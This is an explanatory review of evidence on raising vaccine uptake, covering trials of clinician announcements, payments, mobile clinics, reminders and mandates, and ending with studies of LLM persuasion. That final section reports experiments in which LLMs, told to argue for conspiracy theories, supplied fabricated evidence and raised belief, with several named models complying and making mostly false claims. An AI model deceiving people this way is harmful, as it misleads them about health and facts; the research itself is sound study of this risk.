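This comparison is weaker than it looks. Each trial randomly assigned clinics to the training, but whether a trial taught announcements was not random, and the trials differed in other ways. Trials that also gave clinicians feedback on their vaccination rates had a gain of 9.4 points, compared with 2.4 in the others. Trials with both announcements and feedback gained 11.4 points. Some of the gain attributed to announcements may therefore come from the feedback, which targets doctors' habits rather than parents' beliefs.

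### Information, trust or an easy default

The evidence favors the announcement over the open conversation, which suggests that false beliefs were not the main thing holding these parents back. If they had been, the conversation should have worked better, because it gives a doctor more chance to find and correct a false belief. An announcement contains hardly any information about the vaccine and doesn't cover infertility, autism or whatever else the parent has read about.

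The simplest explanation is that presenting the vaccine as routine makes acceptance the default. A father with no strong view only has to nod, whereas declining means interrupting a doctor and giving a reason. Asking him what he wants to do turns a routine injection into a decision and may suggest there is something to worry about. If this explanation is right, many unvaccinated teenagers have parents who never refused the vaccine but were never offered it as the normal thing to do.

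But an announcement also shows what the doctor thinks, so part of its effect may come from patients' trust in the doctor. The British doctors who would not recommend the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s gave their patients neither the default nor the endorsement, and no trial of announcements can show which absence mattered more.

Pharmacists can recommend a vaccine without giving it, so studies of them can partly separate the effect of a recommendation from that of convenience. In another of the reviews, pharmacists who only promoted vaccination raised uptake by 59% in relative terms, and those who also gave the injections raised it by 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that a recommendation has an effect of its own, though the underlying studies are of poor quality and probably exaggerate both figures. A further review found that face-to-face contact with a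 doctor or nurse raised vaccination more consistently than single measures without it. Trust could explain this, but so could the difficulty of refusing someone in person.

Motivational interviewing gives parents information and a sympathetic listener, and avoids pushing them towards a default. It may suit parents with real doubts, whom an announcement could antagonise, while announcements may suit the larger number who are merely undecided or inattentive. Announcements would then work better on average across all parents, even if only conversation persuaded the most hesitant.

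To separate the effect of information from that of trust, a trial would need to compare the same answers from a trusted person and from a source without that trust. Trials in which people discuss their doubts with a chatbot come closer to this than conversations with a nurse can, because a chatbot can answer every question at length but lacks a family doctor's standing and cannot vaccinate anyone on the spot.

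## Which practical measures raised vaccination

When a doctor announces that a vaccine is due, accepting it becomes the easy choice. Health services can also make vaccination easier by opening clinics at weekends, booking people's appointments or paying their bus fares. Many programmes do several of these things at once and hand out leaflets too, so a trial that finds higher uptake often can't show which part raised it.

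### Separating the parts of a programme

*Effectiveness of interventions to increase vaccine uptake* (Davies, Davies and colleagues, 2026) pooled 237 randomised trials with 4,361,717 participants in high- and upper-middle-income countries. The trials tested measures aimed at patients or parents, not at doctors. For each group in each trial, the researchers recorded what the programme offered, such as reminders or extra clinic hours, and how it reached people, such as by text or in person. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each component added to vaccine uptake.

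Suppose a leaflet multiplies the odds of vaccination by 1.33 in one trial, and the same leaflet plus an evening clinic multiplies them by 1.98 in another. The clinic's contribution is the ratio of these odds ratios, 1.98 divided by 1.33, or 1.49. A ratio of 1 would mean that the clinic added nothing, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it made the programme less effective.

The Bristol team estimated the 1.33 for a typical education programme and the 1.49 for "extended opportunities", meaning extra chances to get a vaccine. If uptake starts at 80%, education alone raises it to 84%, and education with extended opportunities raises it to 89%. If uptake starts at 20%, education alone raises it to 25%, and the two together raise it to 33%.

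As with the trials that taught doctors to make announcements, the components were not randomly assigned to programmes, so places that tried evening clinics may differ in other ways from places that only sent leaflets. The model also assumes that a component multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever accompanies it, but a reminder may have little effect if the clinic is closed when people are free.

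The table gives the main results by age, with 95% credible intervals, which show the range of plausible values. A dash means the synthesis found no clear effect or had too little data.

| Component | Children | Adolescents and young adults | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments to cover costs** | 3.01 (1.49–6.06) | – | 1.47 (1.03–2.16) |
| **Extended opportunities** | 1.37 (0.98–1.95) | – | 1.63 (1.35–2.00) |
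| **Help with appointments** | – | – | 1.38 (1.06–1.78) |
| **Human rather than automated contact** | – | 0.47 (0.21–1.02) | 1.86 (1.42–2.45) |
| **Decision aids** | 2.73 (1.14–7.06) | 0.43 (0.18–0.98) | – |
| **Appeals to social responsibility or peer support** | 1.27 (0.99–1.65) | 2.62 (1.45–5.04) | – |

Many of the intervals are wide. If 80% of children would otherwise get a vaccine, covering their parents' costs could plausibly raise that to between 86% and 96%. The largest estimate in the analysis, 6.42, is for programmes in which a community member and a health professional approached adolescents together. It is based on only two groups of participants, and its interval is 1.94 to 25.62.

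Some results reverse between age groups. Human contact worked better than automated contact among adults but seemed to do worse among adolescents. The Bristol team notes earlier findings that conversation works less well with teenagers, which may explain the difference. Decision aids nearly tripled the odds of vaccination for children but more than halved them for adolescents, for no obvious reason. An analysis that estimates dozens of effects, many of them from only a handful of trials each, will produce some striking results by chance.

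The odds ratio of 1.86 for human contact compares it with automated interaction. Among adults, automated interaction did worse than no interaction (0.72). Multiplying the two ratios suggests that human contact raised the odds of vaccination by about a third compared with no interaction. In trials from 2020 onwards, however, automated interaction helped.

Information about a vaccine's safety or effectiveness had an uptake ratio of only 1.09 across all ages (interval 0.97 to 1.22), compared with 1.49 for extended opportunities to get vaccinated, so extended opportunities look more useful than reassurance. But the synthesis left out studies that weren't randomised, which Davies and colleagues acknowledge may have excluded some attempts to challenge misinformation. Two-thirds of the trials took place in the United States, where patients more often have to pay for health care. When the researchers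 removed the American trials, extended opportunities and covered costs still raised uptake, but several other effects became uncertain or disappeared.

#### Whole programmes compared

The same team had earlier compared whole programmes in *Recipient-focused interventions to increase vaccine uptake in high and upper-middle income countries* (Davies, Davies and colleagues, 2025). They sorted the programmes into six types, all of which raised uptake.

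| Type of programme | Odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Uptake if it would otherwise be 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Several measures together** | 2.09 (1.66–2.63) | 68% |
| **Affordability** (covered costs or rewards) | 1.87 (1.47–2.40) | 65% |
| **Access** | 1.74 (1.35–2.26) | 64% |
| **Education and reminders** | 1.47 (1.29–1.67) | 60% |
| **Reminders** | 1.36 (1.22–1.50) | 58% |
| **Education** | 1.33 (1.19–1.49) | 57% |

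Improving access raised vaccination more than education did here, but the difference was much smaller than in Albarracín's 2024 meta-analysis, where access tripled the odds of vaccination and information had no detectable effect. The two Bristol analyses draw on largely the same trials, so they are not independent. Their results still differ on reminders, which raised uptake when analysed as a type of programme but had no clear effect when analysed as a component. One possible reason is that many reminder programmes also give information about the vaccine or help people book, and the later analysis estimates the effects of those parts separately.

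Effects also varied widely between trials. The team estimates that most trials had odds ratios within a factor of 2.27 of the average for their type of intervention. For reminders, the range is from 0.6, a considerable fall in uptake, to 3.1. Smaller trials tended to report larger effects, either because failed small trials go unpublished or because small programmes can be run more intensively.

Combining measures may help less than the first row suggests. Tan, Zhang and colleagues found in *Estimating the effects of interventions on increasing vaccination* that adding measures to a single one did not significantly improve its effect in most cases. Only 15 of the 260 programmes in the Bristol comparison were in the combined category, and those may have been better funded.

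Neither Bristol analysis covers changes to the health system, such as paying doctors for results. The UK Health Security Agency looked for systematic reviews of such changes and found none that met its criteria, probably because the changes are hard to test in a randomised trial. It also found no eligible reviews of cost-effectiveness, mainly because it had excluded American cost data as irrelevant to Britain.

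### Taking vaccines to remote villages

Individual trials show more clearly what the measures involved and what they cost.

| Trial | Uptake without the measure | Uptake with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sierra Leone**, mobile teams | 6% | 30% | $33 per dose |
| **Rajasthan**, monthly camps | 6% | 18% | $56 per fully vaccinated child |
| **Rajasthan**, camps with food rewards | 6% | 39% | $28 per fully vaccinated child |
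| **Sweden**, cash payment | 71.6% | 75.6% | $24 per person paid |
| **United States**, text messages | 5.1% | 6.1% | Not reported |

In late 2021 the average person in Sierra Leone had to travel three and a half hours each way and spend more than a week's wages to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Meriggi, Voors and colleagues selected 150 villages far from any health post and randomly assigned 100 to a visit (*Last-mile delivery increases vaccine uptake in Sierra Leone*, 2024). A team first asked village leaders for support and answered residents' questions at an evening meeting. Nurses then arrived by motorbike or boat and ran a clinic from sunrise to sunset for two or three days.

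The share of adults vaccinated in the visited villages rose from 9.5% to 30.2%. Meriggi and colleagues estimated the effect at about 26 percentage points. That may be slightly too high, because the visited villages started about three points ahead of the others and rose by 21 points. The estimate also leaves out many people the teams vaccinated, who came from neighbouring villages or had been away when the researchers counted residents. Transport was the largest expense, so carrying several childhood vaccines on the same trip would lower the cost of each.

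The trial also tested persuasion. In half of the visited villages, workers went to up to 20 randomly chosen houses to discuss any worries in private. People in those houses were no more likely to get the vaccine than others in the same village. This may be because the workers made little effort, or because the visited households passed on what they heard. Overall, vaccination was higher in villages with home visits than in villages where the workers spoke to small groups instead, so the evidence on home visits is mixed.

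Beliefs changed less than behaviour. The visits made people more likely to know about the vaccine, but did not significantly change the share who thought vaccines were effective. The estimate for beliefs about safety was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a large one. Among residents who had told the researchers beforehand that they would not take the vaccine, 54% of those who came to the village meeting then took it, compared with 14% of those who stayed away. However, the people who came may have been more open to the idea from the start.

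### Lentils in Rajasthan

Parents in rural Rajasthan, India, could get free childhood vaccines at government health centres, but 45% of the nurses responsible were absent on any given workday. A child needed at least five visits to complete the course. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested two remedies in a study of 134 villages (*Improving immunisation coverage in rural India*, 2010). In 30 villages, a local charity held a vaccination camp on a fixed day every month. In another 30, it held the same camps and also gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each visit and a set of metal plates when the child finished the course. The other 74 villages got no camps.

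After about 18 months, 6% of children aged one to three were fully vaccinated in the villages without camps, 18% in those with camps and 39% in those that also offered rewards. Most families had no vaccination card, so these figures depend largely on mothers' memories. The researchers checked the mothers' answers against the camps' logbooks and the scars left by the tuberculosis vaccine, and found no sign that the errors favoured any group.

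The lentils hardly affected whether parents came at all. In camp villages both with and without lentils, about three-quarters of children got at least one injection. Without lentils, many parents stopped after two or three visits. Banerjee and colleagues infer that these parents had no strong objection to vaccines but kept putting off a tiring errand with no visible benefit. A kilogram of lentils was worth about three-quarters of a day's wage, enough to make the trip worthwhile that day.

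Rewards also halved the cost of each fully vaccinated child, from $56 to $28. A nurse had to staff the camp for three hours however many families came, and the camps with lentils gave about 13 injections a day instead of four or five. The costs come from the paper's results section and J-PAL's *Improving Immunization Rates Through Regular Camps and Incentives in India*; the paper's abstract reverses them.

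Other reward schemes suggest that rewards must depend on vaccination to work. *Interventions addressing routine childhood immunization and its behavioral and social drivers* found success in three of four schemes that gave families goods or phone credit for vaccinating a child, but in neither of two that gave cash unconditionally. But in Zimbabwe, payments that were supposed to depend on vaccination did not raise the number of fully vaccinated children. *Realist Synthesis of the International Theory and Evidence* notes that officials there did not always enforce the condition, and that mobile teams were often delivering the vaccines already.

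### Cash in Sweden

Small payments can also raise vaccination in a rich country. For *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) studied 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49 as their age groups became eligible. The researchers promised some participants about $24 for getting a first dose within 30 days, then checked official records. The payment raised uptake from 71.6% to 75.6%, with a similar effect on rich and poor participants.

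Other participants did exercises meant to persuade them. Writing down the best arguments for vaccination raised people's intention to get the vaccine by 2.7 percentage points, but uptake rose by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. A quiz about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness did not detectably raise uptake either. If the study had measured only intentions, the writing exercise would have looked nearly as good as the payment, which raised intentions by 3.7 points.

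Paying everyone who gets vaccinated is expensive per extra vaccination. In every hundred people, about 76 would collect the money but only four of them would get vaccinated because of it, so each extra vaccination would cost about $450 in payments. Campos-Mercade and colleagues reply that the money isn't lost, because it passes from the government to its citizens.

Critics feared that paying people to get vaccinated would make the vaccine look dangerous or make them less willing to get the next one unpaid. Members of the public who advised the Bristol team also said that people like them might see a reward as a bribe. The evidence is mostly reassuring. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* followed up the Swedish participants, including their records for the unpaid second dose, and found no unintended harm. The review *Do COVID-19 Vaccination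 Policies Backfire?* found little sign that incentives undermine vaccination.

But rewards may have become less effective. In the Bristol team's 2025 comparison, affordability programmes had an odds ratio of 2.32 before 2020 and 1.35 afterwards. The interval for the later estimate (0.94 to 1.94) includes 1, which would mean no effect. About half of the later data concern COVID-19 vaccines, so the change may be weak evidence about childhood vaccines.

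### Text messages and free rides

Reminders are the cheapest of these measures. In November 2022, working with the American pharmacy chain CVS, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues randomly assigned 3.66 million of its customers to receive either no message or one of eight sets of texts about a new COVID-19 booster (*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, 2024). Within 30 days, 5.09% of those who got no message had the booster at CVS. The texts raised this by 1.05 percentage points on average. The gain was still 0.9 points after 90 days, so the texts did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

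One set of texts also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy with the taxi service Lyft. These texts raised uptake by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for the same reminder without the offer. Behavioural scientists the team surveyed had expected the free ride to do best and to more than double uptake. The White House had backed a similar scheme in 2021 without testing it.

The free-ride trial is weak evidence against transport as a barrier in general, because everyone in it had already had COVID-19 vaccinations and the typical resident of the areas studied lived less than two miles from a CVS. Someone without a car who had never managed to get a first dose might have found the offer more useful. Free rides also don't help with childcare or lost wages.

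Another set of texts, meant partly to counter misinformation, gave a link to facts about boosters and a number for asking a pharmacist questions. It raised uptake by 0.95 percentage points, the smallest gain of the eight. The information added nothing measurable to an ordinary reminder, though the differences between most of the messages were too small to show that it did harm. The recipients had already accepted the vaccine at least twice, so they were perhaps the people least likely to need this information.

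Other American trials found similar or somewhat larger gains. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, 12.39% of patients got the booster within four weeks without a reminder, and 13 of 14 messages raised this by between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) tested texts at a Californian health system earlier in the pandemic, and uptake rose by 3.57 percentage points, according to *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, participants who got no reminders did about as well as those who got two.

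The Swedish payment looks four times as effective as the CVS texts when measured in percentage points, but their odds ratios are almost the same, at about 1.2, because the baseline vaccination rate was much lower for the texts. Percentage points are more useful to a health department that wants to know how many people it will reach, but the gain may differ in a town with a different baseline rate.

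### School and work requirements

Governments can also require vaccination for school, work or entry to public places. These rules apply to everyone at once, so the evidence comes from comparing vaccination rates before and after the law changed.

California ended nonmedical exemptions for schoolchildren in 2016, after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland. State records show that the share of kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% in 2016–17. Nearly half of this rise came in 2015–16, before the new rule applied. Over the two years, exemptions for personal beliefs fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, while the share of children admitted on condition that they catch up later fell from 6.9% to 1.9%. Much of the improvement seems to have come from schools following up on missing doses and paperwork rather than from overruling parents who objected.

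Some objectors turned to medical exemptions, which need a doctor's signature. These rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of kindergartners within three years, and in 2019 a second law introduced state review of them. Opponents of both laws protested at the state capitol.

Italy raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten in 2017. Nurseries had to turn away unvaccinated children, and parents of older children faced fines. Coverage with the first measles dose at age two rose from about 87% in 2016 to about 94% in 2019. Coverage had already begun to recover before the law, and a large measles outbreak in 2017 probably persuaded some parents, so the law doesn't account for the whole rise. The law also became an election issue. Two parties that had criticised it took office in 2018 and tried to postpone its enforcement, then backed down.

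France went from three compulsory vaccines to eleven for children born from 2018. The change was clearest for the meningitis C vaccine, which doctors had only recommended before and many babies had missed. In July 2021 President Emmanuel Macron announced that adults would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter cafés and long-distance trains. Nearly a million people booked a vaccination within a day. The Delta variant was spreading and some of them would have booked soon anyway, but such a sudden jump is hard to explain without the announcement. On one weekend that August, more than 200,000 people marched against the requirement.

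An earlier survey had shown little sign of this response. In April 2021, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022, *Payments and freedoms*) asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. Telling some of them that vaccination would bring the same freedoms as a negative test made no difference to their answers. An imagined freedom in a survey is a much weaker incentive than a real ban on sitting in a café.

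A trial at an American hospital group suggests that a deadline can make reminders unnecessary. The employer required all 2,000 employees in the trial to get a COVID-19 vaccine by a set date. In *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence*, Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022) found that texts offering a reserved appointment raised compliance by 4.9 percentage points after two weeks. Two weeks later, close to the deadline, the difference had disappeared. The trial didn't measure the effect of the requirement, because it applied to everyone in the trial.

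Milkman and colleagues describe mandates as effective but "not always popular or feasible". Unlike an evening clinic, a mandate depends on continued political support, and it may be hardest to pass where it is most needed because many parents object. It also leaves parents' opinions unchanged or makes them more hostile, which could matter for vaccines that remain voluntary.

### What a successful measure shows about causes

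A measure can raise uptake without removing whatever lowered it. Offering parents lentils raised vaccination in Rajasthan, but that doesn't mean a lack of lentils had kept it low. Similarly, if a rumour lowers uptake and reminders then raise it, the reminders may have worked only on busy parents who never heard the rumour.

Trials give direct evidence of what would change uptake now, as opposed to what changed it in the past, because they alter one factor, leave the others roughly as they were and count the vaccinations. In remote villages in Sierra Leone, bringing clinics closer, with some help from village meetings, raised vaccination more than correcting false beliefs has in any trial. Yet about 70% of adults there were still unvaccinated after a clinic had been within a short walk for two or three days. Distance was therefore not the only obstacle. Some adults were probably away or busy,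 and others may have doubted the vaccine or seen little need for it.

Average effects also hide differences between groups. *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage*, a review, reports that payments for COVID-19 vaccines influenced people who called themselves undecided more than people who refused. In Sprengholz and colleagues' April survey in Germany, willingness rose significantly only when the hypothetical payment reached 3,250 euros. Many unvaccinated Germans were still waiting their turn at the time, so those who said no even after smaller offers may have been mostly firm refusers.

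This matters most where coverage is already high. If coverage were 92%, the Bristol estimate for extended opportunities among children (an odds ratio of 1.37) would imply a rise to 94%. But that assumes the last 8% respond like the people in the trials, many of whom lived where far fewer were vaccinated. If most of the remaining parents refuse vaccination, the gain will be smaller.

American kindergarten records suggest roughly how much practical measures could raise vaccination. Nationally, at least 3.4% of kindergartners in 2025–26 had neither an exemption nor a record of two MMR doses. Vaccinating all of them, or finding their records, would raise coverage from 92.4% to nearly 96%, enough for herd immunity against measles, without persuading any exempt families. In Idaho, where 17.5% of kindergartners have an exemption, the same effort would raise coverage from 75% to only about 83% if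 none of the exempt children has had both doses.

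## Whether conversations with AI change vaccine beliefs and decisions

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that replies to text with text. The chatbot's operator can instruct the LLM to argue for or against vaccines. Conversations with AI might therefore persuade parents to vaccinate when a leaflet would not, or deter parents who would otherwise have vaccinated.

Researchers have mostly tested whether conversations with AI can reduce vaccine hesitancy. No published trial seems to have had an LLM argue against a vaccine and then counted how many participants got vaccinated. The closest evidence about harm comes from experiments on conspiracy theories.

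### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 then had a typed conversation, usually of five to ten minutes, with an LLM randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, the LLM's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

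The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so the safeguards made little difference. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

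If people are good at recognising good arguments, as Mercier argues, an LLM should persuade them more easily when the evidence is on its side. On average it didn't, presumably because people can't check a dozen factual claims during a chat. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them. But large changes were more common when the evidence was on the LLM's side. When it argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

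Everyone whom the LLM had argued into greater belief then had a second conversation, in which a fresh LLM rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This correction came immediately, reached every participant, and drew on a full record of what the person had been told, conditions that few real corrections would have. Because the correction was immediate, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

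#### Restricting the LLM to accurate claims

In another experiment, with 818 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, often because the accurate facts it presented were evidence against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, arguing for the theory still had 64% of the effect it had without the restriction.

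Belief still rose because true statements can mislead. Only 6% of the claims GPT-4o made in support of the theories were now false, but it could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, much as the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death did. A ban on false statements would therefore remove only some of the harm from a persuasive LLM.

#### Newer models

The last experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four newer LLMs with their ordinary safeguards in place. This table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to argue for a conspiracy theory.

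| LLM | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| **Grok 4** (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| **GPT-5.2** (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so developers can build LLMs that resist such requests. The other three models mostly complied. Of those three, Claude had the smallest share of false claims but raised belief at least as much as the others, which again suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on outright lies.

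These three LLMs changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had. That may be because newer models persuade better, but they also wrote about twice as many words per conversation, and the participants came from a separate sample that was younger than those in the first two experiments.

Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When the LLM had argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the LLM had argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points. People seem more cautious about what they would say in public than about what they privately believe. That caution might slow the spread of a false claim, but a mother who comes to distrust a vaccine can cancel an appointment without posting anything.

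#### From conspiracy theories to vaccines

One common topic was the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Across topics, the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it ranged from 18 points (a cover-up at the Area 51 air base) to 39 points (9/11 as an "inside job"). The gap for the laboratory theory was presumably within that range, but someone can believe the virus escaped from a laboratory and still want the vaccine.

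Even a conspiracy theory about vaccines may change people's beliefs more than their plans. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read an antivaccine conspiracy theory said they would be less likely to immunise an imaginary child. But in de Saint Laurent's experiment, people who saw an antivaccine headline twice believed it more but were no less willing to get vaccinated. We therefore can't calculate the number of missed vaccinations from a 13.6-point rise in belief.

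The study also deliberately recruited undecided participants. This made it possible to compare shifts in both directions, but it left out people with firm views. A father who has already had two children vaccinated without trouble, for example, may be much harder to persuade.

### Persuading parents to accept the HPV vaccine

Experiments in which AI argues for vaccination come closer to measuring real decisions. Three large trials tested whether an LLM could persuade people to get children vaccinated against HPV, and their results seem to conflict.

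Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine, as far as the parents knew. Some parents saw no message. The others spent at least three minutes either reading their government's information about the vaccine or talking with one of two chatbots based on GPT-4o. One chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and the other kept each message to three sentences.

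On average, the parents had put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the official text raised this by 13.5 points compared with no message. The standard chatbot raised it about as much as the official text did, and the chatbot with short messages raised it by about 8 points. After 45 days, parents who had read the official text were still 5.9 points ahead of those who had seen no message, while neither chatbot had a detectable effect. None of the three increased the share of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

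The researchers gave the chatbots each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, which looks like an important advantage. The official text was the same for every parent in a country, yet it did at least as well as the chatbots.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a trial by Xu and colleagues, reached a similar result with 7,368 Americans, some of whom did not yet have children. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7 points, compared with a conversation about something else. A CDC brochure raised these intentions by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The differences between the chatbot and the brochure could be due to chance, although the chatbot more often produced increases of over 30 points. Only 0.4% of the chatbot's claims were medically inaccurate.

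The most encouraging trial took place in China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes and analysed results from 2,671 parents of girls in them. Parents in half of the classes got access to a chatbot for two weeks, while the others got only the existing local promotion of the vaccine. By the end, 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others.

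Most of these were bookings. Only 17 of the 1,294 parents with the chatbot had got their daughters vaccinated, compared with one of the 1,377 without it. Some parents who booked may not have kept the appointment.

#### Why the trials differ

| | Sehgal and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contact with the chatbot** | One conversation of at least 3 minutes | One conversation | Two weeks' access, with reminders |
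| **Comparison** | No message, or official text | Unrelated conversation, or official brochure | Usual local promotion |
| **Intention** | Rose, then faded; official text did at least as well | Rose; brochure not clearly different | No clear effect |
| **Vaccination** | No detectable effect | Not measured | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |

Differences in the comparison group explain much of the apparent conflict. All three trials found some benefit from a chatbot compared with little or nothing. In the two that also tested official text, the chatbot was not clearly better than the text. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, who led the first of these trials, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test".

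The time people spend with each source also matters. In an earlier version of Xu's trial, the chatbot beat the brochure by about four points. But *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, a preliminary report by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) on their own trial, notes that people had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while they talked to the chatbot for 12 minutes on average. Making everyone read for three minutes removes that advantage, but it may make the official text look more effective than it would be in practice. Neil Sehgal told Penn Engineering that hesitant parents might or might not choose to spend that long on a CDC page. If a chatbot keeps them reading, it could be more useful in practice than it looks in his trial.

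Longer contact doesn't explain the result in China, though. The typical parent there logged in once, and the typical session lasted 2.9 minutes. The vaccination results may differ mainly because the researchers counted different things and studied different numbers of people. Suppose Sehgal's chatbots had worked as well as the Chinese one, and each of his four groups contained about 320 parents. Completed vaccinations of 1.3% in a chatbot group and 0.1% in the group without a message would then mean about four vaccinated children in the first group and probably none in the second. A trial of that size could easily miss such a difference.

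#### What the Chinese chatbot changed

The share of the Chinese parents who said they were willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Parents with the chatbot learned a little more about HPV and got slightly better at recognising rumours. The largest difference was that 49% of parents with the chatbot asked a health professional about vaccinating their daughters, compared with 18% of those without it.

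The chatbot probably worked mostly by getting willing parents to act. About a quarter of their questions were about safety and side effects, but many others were about which girls were eligible, what the vaccine cost and where to get it. The researchers also sent regular reminders about the chatbot, and they accept that these alone may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds. A text message with a booking link might have achieved some of the same increase, and comparing it with the chatbot would have shown how much the conversations themselves contributed.

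Cost and scarcity probably help to explain why half of the parents in this trial asked a professional about the HPV vaccine but only 7% had their child vaccinated or booked an appointment. Most Chinese parents have to pay for the vaccine, at $48 a dose for one made in China or $183 for the imported one, which protects against more strains. The parents in the trial preferred the imported vaccine, which was in short supply.

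*Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports an even larger effect in Hong Kong, where about 68% of South Asian residents in the chatbot group got a flu vaccine within three months, compared with 2% of the control group. That gap is twice as large as the one the vaccination camps and lentils produced in Rajasthan, which is a reason to doubt that information alone caused it. Another chatbot trial in Hong Kong, among people aged 65 and over, had a more typical result, with 50.5% against 35.5%.

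### What makes AI persuasive

An LLM seems to persuade mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence quickly. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes follow-up work on chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, in which the persuasive effect disappeared when researchers told the LLM not to present counterevidence. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants, in which conversations with an LLM reduced false beliefs whether or not people knew they were talking to AI.

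This is some evidence against the view that people respond mainly to sources they trust. But in the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the LLM argued. Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

Conversing with an AI may be only slightly more persuasive than reading a single message it wrote. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot, a single AI-written message and material written by experts. The chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 0.64 standard deviations, the single message by 0.60 and the expert material by 0.35. For colonoscopy, the AI messages had no advantage over the expert material. The trial was too small to show that the chatbot and the single message were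 equally effective, but any benefit from conversation was probably modest. If the same is true of antivaccine arguments, a well-written post could do much of the harm that people fear from chatbots.

Tailoring messages to their audience has also had mixed results. *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction* (Lu, 2025) tested AI-written corrections of vaccine myths, tailored to particular kinds of people, on 1,435 Americans. Messages for extraverts reduced false beliefs roughly as much as a good general-purpose correction, but didn't improve attitudes to vaccination overall. Messages for people who believe in pseudoscience were ineffective, and sometimes worsened attitudes to vaccination among those who believed in it most strongly.

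#### AI compared with human persuaders

LLMs have not been clearly more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. However, results varied widely between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Most of the studies used GPT-3 or GPT-4, and their health messages were single texts rather than conversations.

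Better models may be more persuasive, but size is not the main reason. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 19 LLMs and 76,977 people, which found that instructions and extra training in persuasion mattered far more than model size. In their own experiment, with 835 people, Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small, freely available LLM on conspiracy websites. When they trained it further on persuasive arguments, its texts on political questions changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than before. Texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

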